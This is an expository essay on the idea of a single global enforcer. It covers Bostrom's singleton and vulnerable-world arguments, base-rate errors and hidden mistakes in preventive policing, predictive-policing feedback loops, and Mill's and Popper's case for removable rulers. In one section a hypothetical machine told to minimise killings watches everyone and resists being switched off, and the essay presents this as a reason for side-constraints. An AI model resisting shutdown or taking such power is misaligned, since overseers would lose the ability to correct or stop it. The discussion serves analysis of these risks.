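# A single global enforcer: how its errors arise, spread and escape correction

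## What a single global enforcer is and why some people want one

A single global enforcer is an authority, human or machine, that can stop forbidden acts anywhere on Earth and that no rival can stop. None has ever existed. Governments police their own territories with mixed success, and international bodies such as the United Nations work only as far as governments cooperate. Today the case for a single enforcer comes largely from writers on catastrophic technology. They reason that if a handful of people could one day kill hundreds of millions, someone would have to be able to stop every such group, every time. Such an authority could also be wrong about who is dangerous or what to forbid, and nobody could overrule it.

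### Singletons and sole enforcers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, whether internal or external, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

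The definition leaves open who rules and how. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine strong enough that no one could thwart its plans. Bostrom adds that a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he also allows for a dominant superpower that could impose a rescue plan on everyone else in a dire enough emergency. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, describe a current version of this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In their scenario, the United States races to build advanced AI and uses its lead to take unilateral control of AI development worldwide. They advise against it and see a high risk of harmful lock-in, a state in which nobody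 can any longer displace some set of values or rulers.

A sole enforcer doesn't need to control as much as a singleton does. It must be safe from overthrow by any rival, but it might enforce only a short list of prohibitions and leave taxes and borders to others. How long its role stays this limited depends on who writes the list. An enforcer that decides for itself what to forbid can forbid people to withhold taxes, and it is then a full singleton. A singleton can also exist without an enforcer. Bostrom, for example, counts as a singleton a world in which every advanced culture has come to accept the same basic values.

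### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom's 2019 paper compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray. No one has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody has been especially careful. Nobody can put a ball back, and if one country suppresses an idea, someone in another will sooner or later have it again.

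Bostrom illustrates a black ball with "easy nukes", a thought experiment that changes the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a weapon turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Suppose that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have begged colleagues to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the displaced students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. After the first few cities burned, it could have confiscated batteries and window panes, but bits of glass would still have been everywhere. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic,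 people live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police may shoot on the spot anyone who has the wrong materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this case. It is the claim that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

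Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition" and says it has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crime virtually impossible, even crime that more than 99 percent of the population strongly condemns. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when governments see vital security interests at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many people and governments act from self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

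Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might be ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity about what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and if each of them could destroy a city, civilization would not last long. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, but the argument could hold even if the true share were much lower, because a single capable person would be enough if one release of a pathogen could kill billions.

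Even certain capture would not deter members of the apocalyptic residual, because they have already accepted the loss of whatever a court could take from them. Punishment would also come too late to save the city. Changing people's motives would help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent. This is because nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one malicious user to wreck civilization, or ten, or thousands, and he spreads the probability roughly evenly over those orders of magnitude. If the residual has 8,000 members, for example, the range from one person to 8,000 covers about 3.9 factors of ten, and halving the residual removes log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a factor of ten. The halving therefore averts 0.3/3.9 of the dangerous cases, a little under 8 percent.

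In Bostrom's view, censorship, control of materials and a head start for protective technologies would each protect against some inventions but not others. That leaves preventive policing as the general answer, which means intervening before a harmful act based on a prediction that it will happen.

Such policing would have to work everywhere. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Governments themselves are also a danger. He imagines a technology that lets whichever side strikes first in a nuclear war survive more or less unharmed. Each side would then have reason to attack for fear that the other was about to, and policing citizens would not help. So Bostrom adds a second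 requirement, global governance strong enough to bind states where survival is at stake. Voluntary agreement has a poor record here. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war threatened them, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

Bostrom doubts that the world could wait for a black ball to appear before creating an enforcer. A surveillance system takes years to build, and a dangerous discovery might first be used within days or hours. The capacity would have to exist beforehand, even if it were mostly idle. This is perhaps the most demanding step in the argument, because people would have to set up the enforcer before they had seen the threat, and then keep it.

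### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates an extreme form of preventive policing with the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify in real time what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. When a program flags something suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings.

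The design includes protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them, and both machines and people monitor the officers for abuse. The officers see only the feeds that a program selects. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other ways such a system could be used.

Bostrom calculates that if the price of continuous surveillance fell to about 140 dollars per person a year, watching the whole world population would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. He is assuming that price rather than forecasting it. For eight billion people, the total would be roughly 1.1 trillion dollars a year. He thinks the savings from reducing ordinary crime could plausibly exceed the cost.

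### Where Bostrom stops

Bostrom leaves open whether the world should build any of this. He regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance and global governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not decide whether the reason outweighs the objections, which he says little about because he takes them to be well known. The reason supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle disputes between states where failure would mean devastation. It gives no independent support to a general power over how people live.

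Bostrom himself warns that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would create an order with a "single point of failure", a part with no backup whose failure brings down the whole. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest group captured that government, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress", since the regime might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He mentions safeguards, including "structured transparency", under which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system can operate, but leaves open how likely they are to work in practice.

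The earlier essay on singletons explains why a bad world government would be worse than a bad state. When a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system today, competitors overtake it, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and the example of better-run neighbors encourages reformers. Other states may also invade. None of this would help under a bad singleton, and Bostrom thinks one might last forever if surveillance let it put down every internal challenge. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the hazard by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, but that safeguard depends on the singleton already being good.

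Even a well-meaning enforcer would fail to prevent some disasters. In 1954, American scientists preparing a thermonuclear test, Castle Bravo, calculated that it would yield 6 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom uses the case to introduce inventions with hidden dangers, which even perfectly coordinated decision makers would adopt because they had misjudged the risks. A single authority in charge of dangerous technology could make the same mistake on behalf of everyone.

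### A machine told to prevent killing

A sole enforcer could also arise unintentionally, from the wording of a rule for a powerful machine. Philosophers distinguish agent-neutral rules, which give every agent the same goal, from agent-relative rules, which govern each agent's own conduct. "Minimize killings, whoever commits them" is agent-neutral. A machine that follows it gives a stranger's murder the same weight as one it commits itself, so it has reason to watch everybody, to disarm anyone who might kill, and to resist being switched off if killings would then increase. "Do not kill" is agent-relative, and a machine can satisfy it by doing nothing. Robert Nozick called limits of this sort, which restrict how an agent may pursue its goals, "side-constraints", a term that *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) takes up. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written by the AI company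 Anthropic, uses them for its model Claude. Its absolute prohibitions forbid Claude to assist in a bioweapons attack but do not direct it to prevent such attacks, so Claude can always comply by refusing to act. Anthropic concedes that this has a drawback, since Claude should not undermine human oversight even where doing so would stop someone else's far more dangerous attack. A constitution for a "deontological agent" in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) likewise bars the agent from breaking a moral constraint even when others will otherwise commit worse breaches.

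### The position at the end of 2026

No body with such powers exists at the end of 2026, and the official proposals for overseeing AI would not create one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The "Manchester Compact" that Britain proposes in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) consists of four guardrails and names no body to enforce them. Barnett and Scher go much further with their "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI development worldwide, but even that would not cover any other dangerous technology.

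Governments have always made the kinds of mistake a sole enforcer might make, but rivals, courts, voters or successors have corrected some of them. Without those checks, three kinds of failure matter most. The enforcer may misjudge threats, treating harmless people as dangerous or missing real plots. It may hold mistaken values and efficiently enforce a rule that nobody should enforce. Or it may be captured, so that its power serves a faction, an ideology or the enforcer itself.

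## How preventive enforcement misjudges threats and hides its mistakes

An enforcer that acts before a crime has to rely on prediction. Because real plotters are so rare, even a very accurate system would flag mostly harmless people. Once the enforcer had stopped them, nobody could see what they would otherwise have done, so it could make millions of mistakes and discover almost none of them.

### Most of the people flagged would be innocent

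Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged person is a real plotter. The base rate, b, is the share of plotters in the population. The detection rate, d, is the share of plotters whom the system flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of innocent people whom it flags. Flagged plotters then make up b × d of the population and flagged innocents make up (1 − b) × f, so

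P(plotter, given a flag) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Bostrom assumes one plotter per million people, or 8,000 worldwide. If a system flagged 99 percent of them and only 0.1 percent of everyone else, it would catch 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,010 for each plotter caught, so a flagged person would have slightly less than one chance in 1,000 of being a plotter. Better detection would hardly improve these odds. A system that caught every plotter would still flag 1,000 innocent people for each one, because nearly all the people it flags are innocent.

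These error rates are optimistic, because real systems can do worse even when predicting something far more common than a plot to destroy a city. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a widely used hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalized patients and still missed 67 percent of those with sepsis.

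Bostrom thinks that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The system in the example flags ten times as many innocent people per plotter. To reach a hundred to one, it would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000 while still catching 99 percent of plotters. Bostrom also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who, according to some set of unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 percent chance of attempting such an attack. A flag in the example indicates only a 0.1 percent chance, so under that policy the police could not jail anyone on a flag alone.

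The ratio depends heavily on how common plotters are. If only one person in 100 million were a plotter, the same system would flag about 101,000 innocents for each plotter it caught. The false-positive rate also needs a time period, since the High-tech Panopticon would judge everyone continuously. If 0.1 percent were the daily rate and the errors fell at random, the system would flag about 31 percent of humanity at least once a year. More likely, it would keep flagging the same people, those with unusual jobs or habits. That would reduce the number of people flagged but make life much worse for those who were.

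Detaining many innocent people for each plotter doesn't settle whether the policy is wrong, because missing a plotter does far more harm than detaining an innocent person. If each plotter would kill a million people, jailing 1,010 innocent people to stop one plotter saves many more lives than it ruins. But this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. If one person in a million is a plotter, the expected number of deaths caused by a randomly chosen person is one, before any screening. An enforcer that considered a life in prison less bad than a death would then have grounds to lock up everybody. Screening narrows the group, but an enforcer can tell how far only if it knows its own error rates.

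Gentler measures would reduce the harm of each mistake. Bostrom suggests that the authorities might keep people they only weakly suspect away from dangerous equipment and materials, or require only people on a list to wear the freedom tag. In the example, that list would still include 8 million innocent people.

### What an independent appeal is worth

A second judgment can remove most of these errors. If every flagged person gets a hearing, and the hearings clear 99 percent of the innocent and uphold 99 percent of the cases against plotters, about 80,000 innocent people and 7,841 plotters remain in custody, or roughly ten innocent people for each plotter. The hearings free 79 plotters, in addition to the 80 whom the alarm missed.

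| Arrangement | Plotters held | Innocent people held | Innocents per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm with 0.1% false positives | 7,920 | 8,000,000 | 1,010 |
| Alarm with 0.01% false positives | 7,920 | 800,000 | 101 |
| Alarm (0.1%) and independent appeal | 7,841 | 80,000 | 10 |
| Alarm (0.1%) and appeal that repeats half the alarm's mistakes | 7,841 | 4,040,000 | 515 |

The gain depends on the appeal being independent, meaning that it is no more likely to misjudge an innocent person whom the alarm flagged than one it did not. Many false alarms would break this condition. A chemist who buys the same ingredients as a bomb maker will trigger the alarm, and will also look suspicious to a tribunal that reads the same purchase records. If the appeal repeats half of the alarm's mistakes and clears 99 percent of the rest, the ratio rises back to 515 to one. An appeal therefore needs evidence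 that the alarm lacked, such as an interview or a search, and reviewers who do not share the enforcer's faults.

Bostrom describes a version of the Panopticon in which 100 random citizens watch an anonymized feed, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Because the citizens all watch the same scene, they contribute more opinions about it but no new evidence.

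*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the bail judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, so a human hearing is no guarantee of a 99 percent filter. It also matters when reviewers see the algorithm's assessment. In experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants weighed testimony in legal cases with help from an AI system. When the system's assessment was wrong, people who had given their own verdict first stayed closer to the testimony than people who saw the assessment first. An appeal tribunal would find it hard to reach its own view first, because it knows that the alarm has flagged everyone who comes before it. It could get around this by also hearing some people the alarm had not flagged.

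The accused must also be able to answer the case against them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a police risk list whose operators neither reveal the model nor let anyone on the list challenge its factors or data. A sole enforcer would have a good reason for the same secrecy, since publishing the warning signs of a plot would help plotters avoid them. But an appellant who cannot see the evidence can add little to it, so the tribunal would again have to rely on the enforcer's file.

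### Why the mistakes stay hidden

So far the example has treated the error rates as known. A real enforcer would have to estimate them, but preventive action destroys the evidence it would need. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which gave the problem its name, uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. When the judge refuses bail, "we are blind to the counterfactual" (De-Arteaga, 2018).

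Preventive enforcement hides only one kind of error, which is acting against someone harmless. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains this with loans. A borrower who defaults costs the lender money and appears in its accounts, but when the lender rejects someone who would have repaid, the applicant bears the loss and the mistake doesn't appear in the data. Similarly, if an enforcer misses a plotter, the plotter may destroy a city and everyone will know, but a harmless person it detains looks exactly like a plotter it stopped in time.

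*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defendants by whether they would commit a crime with and without cash bail. "Safe" defendants would not offend in either case, and "preventable" ones would offend only if the judge did not set bail. Others would offend either way, and a "backlash" group would offend only if the judge set it. Only detaining the preventable group does any good. But once the judge sets bail, neither the safe nor the preventable commit a crime, so both appear in the record as successes. An enforcer could truthfully report that none of its 8 million detainees had ever attacked anyone, even if few of them had intended to.

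Some interventions reveal whether the enforcer's suspicion was correct. If the police open a garage and find a half-built bomb, they know they had the right person. Mistakes are hardest to detect when the enforcer acts early, on weak signs, before there is anything to find. When someone can use a technology within hours, the enforcer is under pressure to act at that early stage.

The threshold for intervention tends to become stricter because only missed threats are visible. After an attack, officials are under pressure to tighten it, and no comparable event ever creates pressure to loosen it. Old case files have the same bias. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a microlending company that wanted to test an algorithm on past decisions. The repayment record showed who was right when the algorithm would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, but there was no record when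 it would have approved a loan that the officer had refused. An enforcer could likewise use its files to work out what a stricter rule would have caught and how many innocent people it would have wrongly targeted, but not whether a milder rule would have been safe.

In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) shows that even a perfectly rational decision maker can get stuck in this way. In Wei's model, people from a uniform group arrive one at a time. Accepting someone brings a gain if that person succeeds and a loss if not, while rejecting them has no payoff and reveals nothing. If future rewards count for less than present ones, the best policy is to keep accepting people until the expected gain, including the value of what the decision maker learns, falls to zero. The policy begins leniently, because the decision maker learns the most from early cases,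 and grows stricter as data accumulate. Once the decision maker stops accepting people, it gets no new data, so its belief about the group no longer changes.

Suppose, for example, that 90 percent of some group are harmless and that release is worthwhile whenever the true figure exceeds 80 percent. The authority releases ten of them and three offend, which would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. The authority now estimates that only 70 percent are harmless. If it stops releasing them, it will never see the evidence that would correct the estimate.

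Trials in real courts differ on whether risk-assessment tools are harsher than judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. In a related Utah trial, analyzed by Imai and colleagues, the judges were usually harsher. In 52.7 percent of all cases, judges working without the tool demanded cash bail where it would have recommended release. The share fell to 46.1 percent when judges saw the recommendation. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggests that unless a community weighs missed court dates and new crimes heavily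 enough, the tool's recommendations are needlessly severe, and detention decisions in general may be too. A sole enforcer guarding against mass death would weigh a missed threat far more heavily than any county court does, so by this standard its severity would almost automatically count as justified.

### Runaway feedback

An enforcer also decides where to look, and it finds threats mainly where it looks. If it uses those finds to decide where to look next, an early error can grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved this for a simple urn model.

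In a model by Ensign and colleagues, one police officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds balls of two colors, one for each area, and their proportions represent the current estimate of where crime happens. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, a new ball of the same color goes into the urn. If not, nothing changes. The model assumes that an officer on patrol discovers crime at its true rate, without prejudice. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

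When the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each color, so it need not reflect the equal rates. With one ball of each color at the start, every split is equally likely, and chance in the early days determines which one occurs.

When the rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 percent. If the urn starts half and half, B supplies 52.4 percent of the first new balls. The officer then goes to B a little more often and finds even more crime there as a result. When B has 60 percent of the balls, it supplies 62.3 percent of the new ones. When it has 90 percent, it supplies 90.8 percent. B's share of the new balls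 is always larger than its current share of the urn, so its share of the urn creeps up until it reaches 100 percent.

That result holds in the very long run, and with rates this close, B's share grows slowly. If the urn began with 100 balls of each color and the officer made one patrol a day, B would still have only about 60 percent of the balls after four centuries. Larger differences and more frequent discoveries speed up the growth. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in a 2016 simulation. They paired the area with the most recorded incidents with the area that had the second most. The first area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days its share was heading toward 100 percent.

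Crimes that residents report limit the feedback loop, because they enter the data regardless of where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and the rates are again 10 and 11 percent, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives B 53.6 percent of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4. A preventive enforcer would receive far fewer such reports, because a plot that nobody has yet carried out has no victim to call the police, as a burglary does, and only occasionally an informer.

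The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If the officer goes to A 90 percent of the time, the police discard 90 percent of the crimes found there and only 10 percent of those found in B. The chance of adding a ball for A is then 0.9 × 0.1 times A's crime rate, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.9 times B's crime rate. Both crime rates are multiplied by 0.09, so the urn grows in proportion to actual crime. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, and applied the same filter to its input data without changing the software. Its predictions then fluctuated widely around the correct rates.

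The correction works only if every area has some chance of being patrolled, since no weighting can account for crimes in a place that patrols never visit. It also assumes that discoveries and reports follow the true crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail if they don't.

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared predictive systems with the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots, and found feedback loops in both. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse in the long run. In some cases the bias sent too many officers to White neighborhoods, the reverse of what earlier studies of other cities had found. Such loops amplify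 whatever bias the data and the method introduce, and nobody can predict its direction.

Semsar and colleagues also review evidence on where the bias comes from. Chapman and colleagues fed PredPol artificial crimes scattered at random, and clear hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days. When they removed the feedback, none formed. In a simulation of Bogotá, Akpinar and colleagues used only crimes that victims had reported, and the system still neglected districts where people report crime less often. A field trial by Brantingham and colleagues found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. The trial did not track patrol allocation over a long period, so it provides little evidence about runaway feedback.

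Biased searches can produce an algorithm biased in the opposite direction. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider police who search pedestrians for contraband. Officers normally search people whose behavior looks suspicious, so they find contraband more often than they would by searching people at random. If they are prejudiced against one group, they search its members on weaker grounds and find contraband less often. An algorithm trained on the results therefore rates that group as relatively safe. But the algorithm inherits the prejudice if it predicts whom the police would search, or if it treats everyone they did not search as innocent.

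The reversal requires an outcome that the search itself reveals, such as contraband in a pocket. An enforcer that detains people for what they might do next year has no such outcome. It can record only that its officers judged someone dangerous, and a system trained on that record learns to reproduce the officers' judgment, including their prejudice.

Universal surveillance could still have the feedback problem. PredPol's model comes from the study of earthquake aftershocks, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the explanation that it suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere, so no earthquake goes unrecorded. A freedom tag on every neck would provide similar coverage, which is a real advantage over patrols. But unlike a seismograph, which measures the earthquake itself, the tag records only pictures and sound that someone has to interpret.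 Freedom officers would watch only the feeds that a program selected. If their findings then trained the program, the feedback loop would start again, with the officers' attention in place of the patrols. Kinds of behavior that the program had learned to ignore would produce no findings, and so no reason to look at them again. That would hide real plots as well as wasted searches. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's version of this worry, which is that concentrated policing suppresses crime where the police look and lets it rise where they don't.

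### Testing the remedies

The direct remedy for selective labels is to release some people at random and see what they do. Wei finds that a decision maker who cares about average results over an unlimited future should always accept people with some positive probability, whatever it currently believes, so that it never gets stuck rejecting them. Among Utah defendants whom both the judge and the tool would release, 9.8 percent were arrested again for a new offense within two years. Courts could tolerate a somewhat higher rate among a small random sample of the other defendants, because releasing them would show whether detention was necessary.

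Releasing a random sample of flagged people to test the enforcer's estimate is far too dangerous when the threats are catastrophic. In the worked example, a 1 percent sample is 80,000 people, including about 79 plotters who can each destroy a city. A smaller test would still risk a city and would reveal little. If the enforcer released 1,000 flagged people, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one was a plotter. If nothing happened, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of flagged people were plotters, a limit three times the 0.1 percent the example assumed.

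A better version of the idea is to release suspects and watch them closely. The enforcer steps in only when they begin to act, which reveals their intentions. Whether this is feasible depends on how long the weapon takes to use, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent activity. Bostrom raises these questions about surveillance in general. Close watch could work for a bomb that takes months to build, but if someone can release a pathogen in a moment, the enforcer might not get its evidence until the outbreak begins.

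Outside audit avoids that risk. Auditors can check whether the enforcer followed its own rules, whether the alleged materials existed, and whether the alarm detects actors who pose as plotters. Outside researchers found the sepsis alarm's failures when they tested it, but they had the advantage that sepsis shows itself whether or not the alarm goes off. An auditor who reads a detainee's file has no such evidence and can only offer another opinion about what the person would have done.

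Opinions can stand in for missing outcomes to some extent. De-Arteaga's remedy for selective labels fills in unseen outcomes when human experts agree with great confidence, but it fails without warning if the experts share a mistake. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025) reports a pilot study with invented offenders in which large language models agreed with one another more than human experts did, and consistently gave higher risk scores. An auditor who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have preferred the models' more severe assessments, though the study could not show that they were more accurate.

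Comparing two authorities with different rules reveals more than either's record alone, because it can measure the difference in their false positives even though nobody has observed them. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this for two decision systems that handle randomly assigned cases. Suppose two courts each receive 1,000 similar defendants, of whom an unknown number, H, are harmless. The strict court releases 700, and 630 of them stay out of trouble. The lenient court releases 800, and 710 stay out of trouble. The strict court has wrongly detained H − 630 people and the lenient one H − 710. Subtracting one from the other cancels H and shows that the strict court has wrongly detained 80 more people. It has also prevented 20 more crimes, since 70 of the defendants it released offended, compared with 90 of those the lenient court released. The public can then debate whether preventing 20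 crimes justifies 80 needless detentions. From the strict court's record alone, they would know only that it had wrongly detained between 0 and 300 people.

This method produced the clearest finding in the Wisconsin trial, which compared one judge's decisions with and without the tool's recommendations. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated bounds on how the tool would have performed alone, and found that it would have made more errors than the judge, particularly more false positives.

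Other ways of correcting for selective labels also depend on differences among decision makers. The contraction method of Lakkaraju and colleagues starts with defendants whose behavior after release is on record because the most lenient judges released them. It then estimates how an algorithm would have performed if it had detained more of them. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for unobserved outcomes.

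Whole jurisdictions can also be compared, though more roughly. Liu and colleagues contrast New Jersey, which adopted algorithmic risk assessment for bail in 2017, with California, where voters rejected a similar proposal. Pretrial detention in New Jersey has since fallen by 67 percent. Liu and colleagues caution that such tools often arrive alongside wider reforms, so nobody can credit the whole fall to the algorithm. Even so, when a state detains far fewer people without disaster, its stricter neighbors can use that as evidence.

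If a sole enforcer applies one rule everywhere, there is no second court to compare results with. It could deliberately tell some regions or officers to apply a milder threshold. But the milder regions would then release plotters whom the stricter ones would have held, so for catastrophic threats this would put cities at risk just as random release would. Independent states differ in strictness without being told to, because they disagree about how much risk to accept. According to the vulnerable world argument, a state that watches its citizens less closely endangers everyone else, and a sole enforcer would exist largely to make such states comply. That would remove the comparison that could show whether its own rule was too severe.

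## Mistaken values and the fallibilist case for removable rulers

An enforcer could identify every plotter correctly and still do great harm, if it forbade something people ought to be free to do or protected something that ought to end. Such mistakes are harder to find than false alarms. Whether a detainee was planning an attack is at least a question of fact, whereas people who disagree about values also disagree about what would count as a mistake. An old line of argument in political philosophy concludes that rulers must therefore be removable. It starts from fallibilism, the view that any belief might turn out to be false, however well supported it seems. In outline:

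1. Any authority may be wrong, both about facts and about what matters.
2. Some of its errors may be serious, and it will feel as sure of those as of everything else it believes.
3. Errors come to light when people can see the results of a policy and argue about what the results mean.
4. Discovering an error achieves nothing unless somebody can then change the policy.
5. Rulers often defend their mistakes, so the power to change a policy cannot depend on their consent.
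6. It must therefore be possible for people outside the authority to discover its errors and undo them, if necessary by removing it.

The conclusion leaves room for a sole enforcer that a world electorate could dismiss. It condemns one that nobody can dismiss.

### Acting on a belief and forbidding people to dispute it

John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. Experience alone is not enough, he writes, because people need discussion to see what most facts mean. For example, the clean record of the enforcer's 8 million detainees would look like success unless somebody was free to suggest that most of them were harmless.

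Mill holds that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility, because they settle the question for other people without letting them hear the other side. He considers the objection that governments should act on their best judgment when they honestly believe a doctrine is dangerous, as they do when they tax or go to war. They have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never do either. Mill answers that a government may presume an opinion is true if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, but may not assume it is true in order to stop anyone from refuting it. A fallible ruler has a right to confidence only if people are free to contradict it. On this view, an enforcer may close a laboratory on uncertain evidence but may not silence the people who say the laboratory was harmless.

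An enforcer would probably call such people dangerous without addressing whether they were mistaken. Mill argues that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, and needs as much discussion as the opinion itself.

His argument fits less well where speech itself would help someone build a weapon, as revealing Szilard's secret would have in the story of easy nukes. An enforcer could ban the recipe and permit arguments about the ban, and in most cases that would be enough. But a scientist who believed a forbidden process was safe might have to describe it to show why. The enforcer could let cleared experts hear such arguments in private, but the public would then have to trust the experts and whoever chose them.

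Mill argues that persecution can suppress true opinions. He writes that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Later persecution rooted Protestantism out of Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian Empire. The one advantage he grants a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it, until it reappears in circumstances that let it escape persecution long enough to grow strong. Under a sole enforcer that watched everyone and never relaxed, those circumstances would never arise.

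### How to get rid of bad rulers

Karl Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, blames Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. Answers such as "the best" or "the wisest" sound convincing because nobody would argue for the worst or the most foolish. But even people who ask the question admit that rulers often fall short and that good ones are hard to find. Popper asks instead how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He distinguishes governments that the ruled can dismiss without bloodshed, for example by an election, from those they can remove only by revolution and so, in most cases, cannot remove at all. He would rather accept a bad policy under the first kind, as long as people can work peacefully to change it, than submit to a wise and benevolent tyrant.

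More than forty years later, in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) stressed that this argument does not depend on majorities usually being right. He preferred democracy because he thought that dictatorship was certainly evil, and that even a benevolent dictator would do wrong by taking responsibility away from everyone else.

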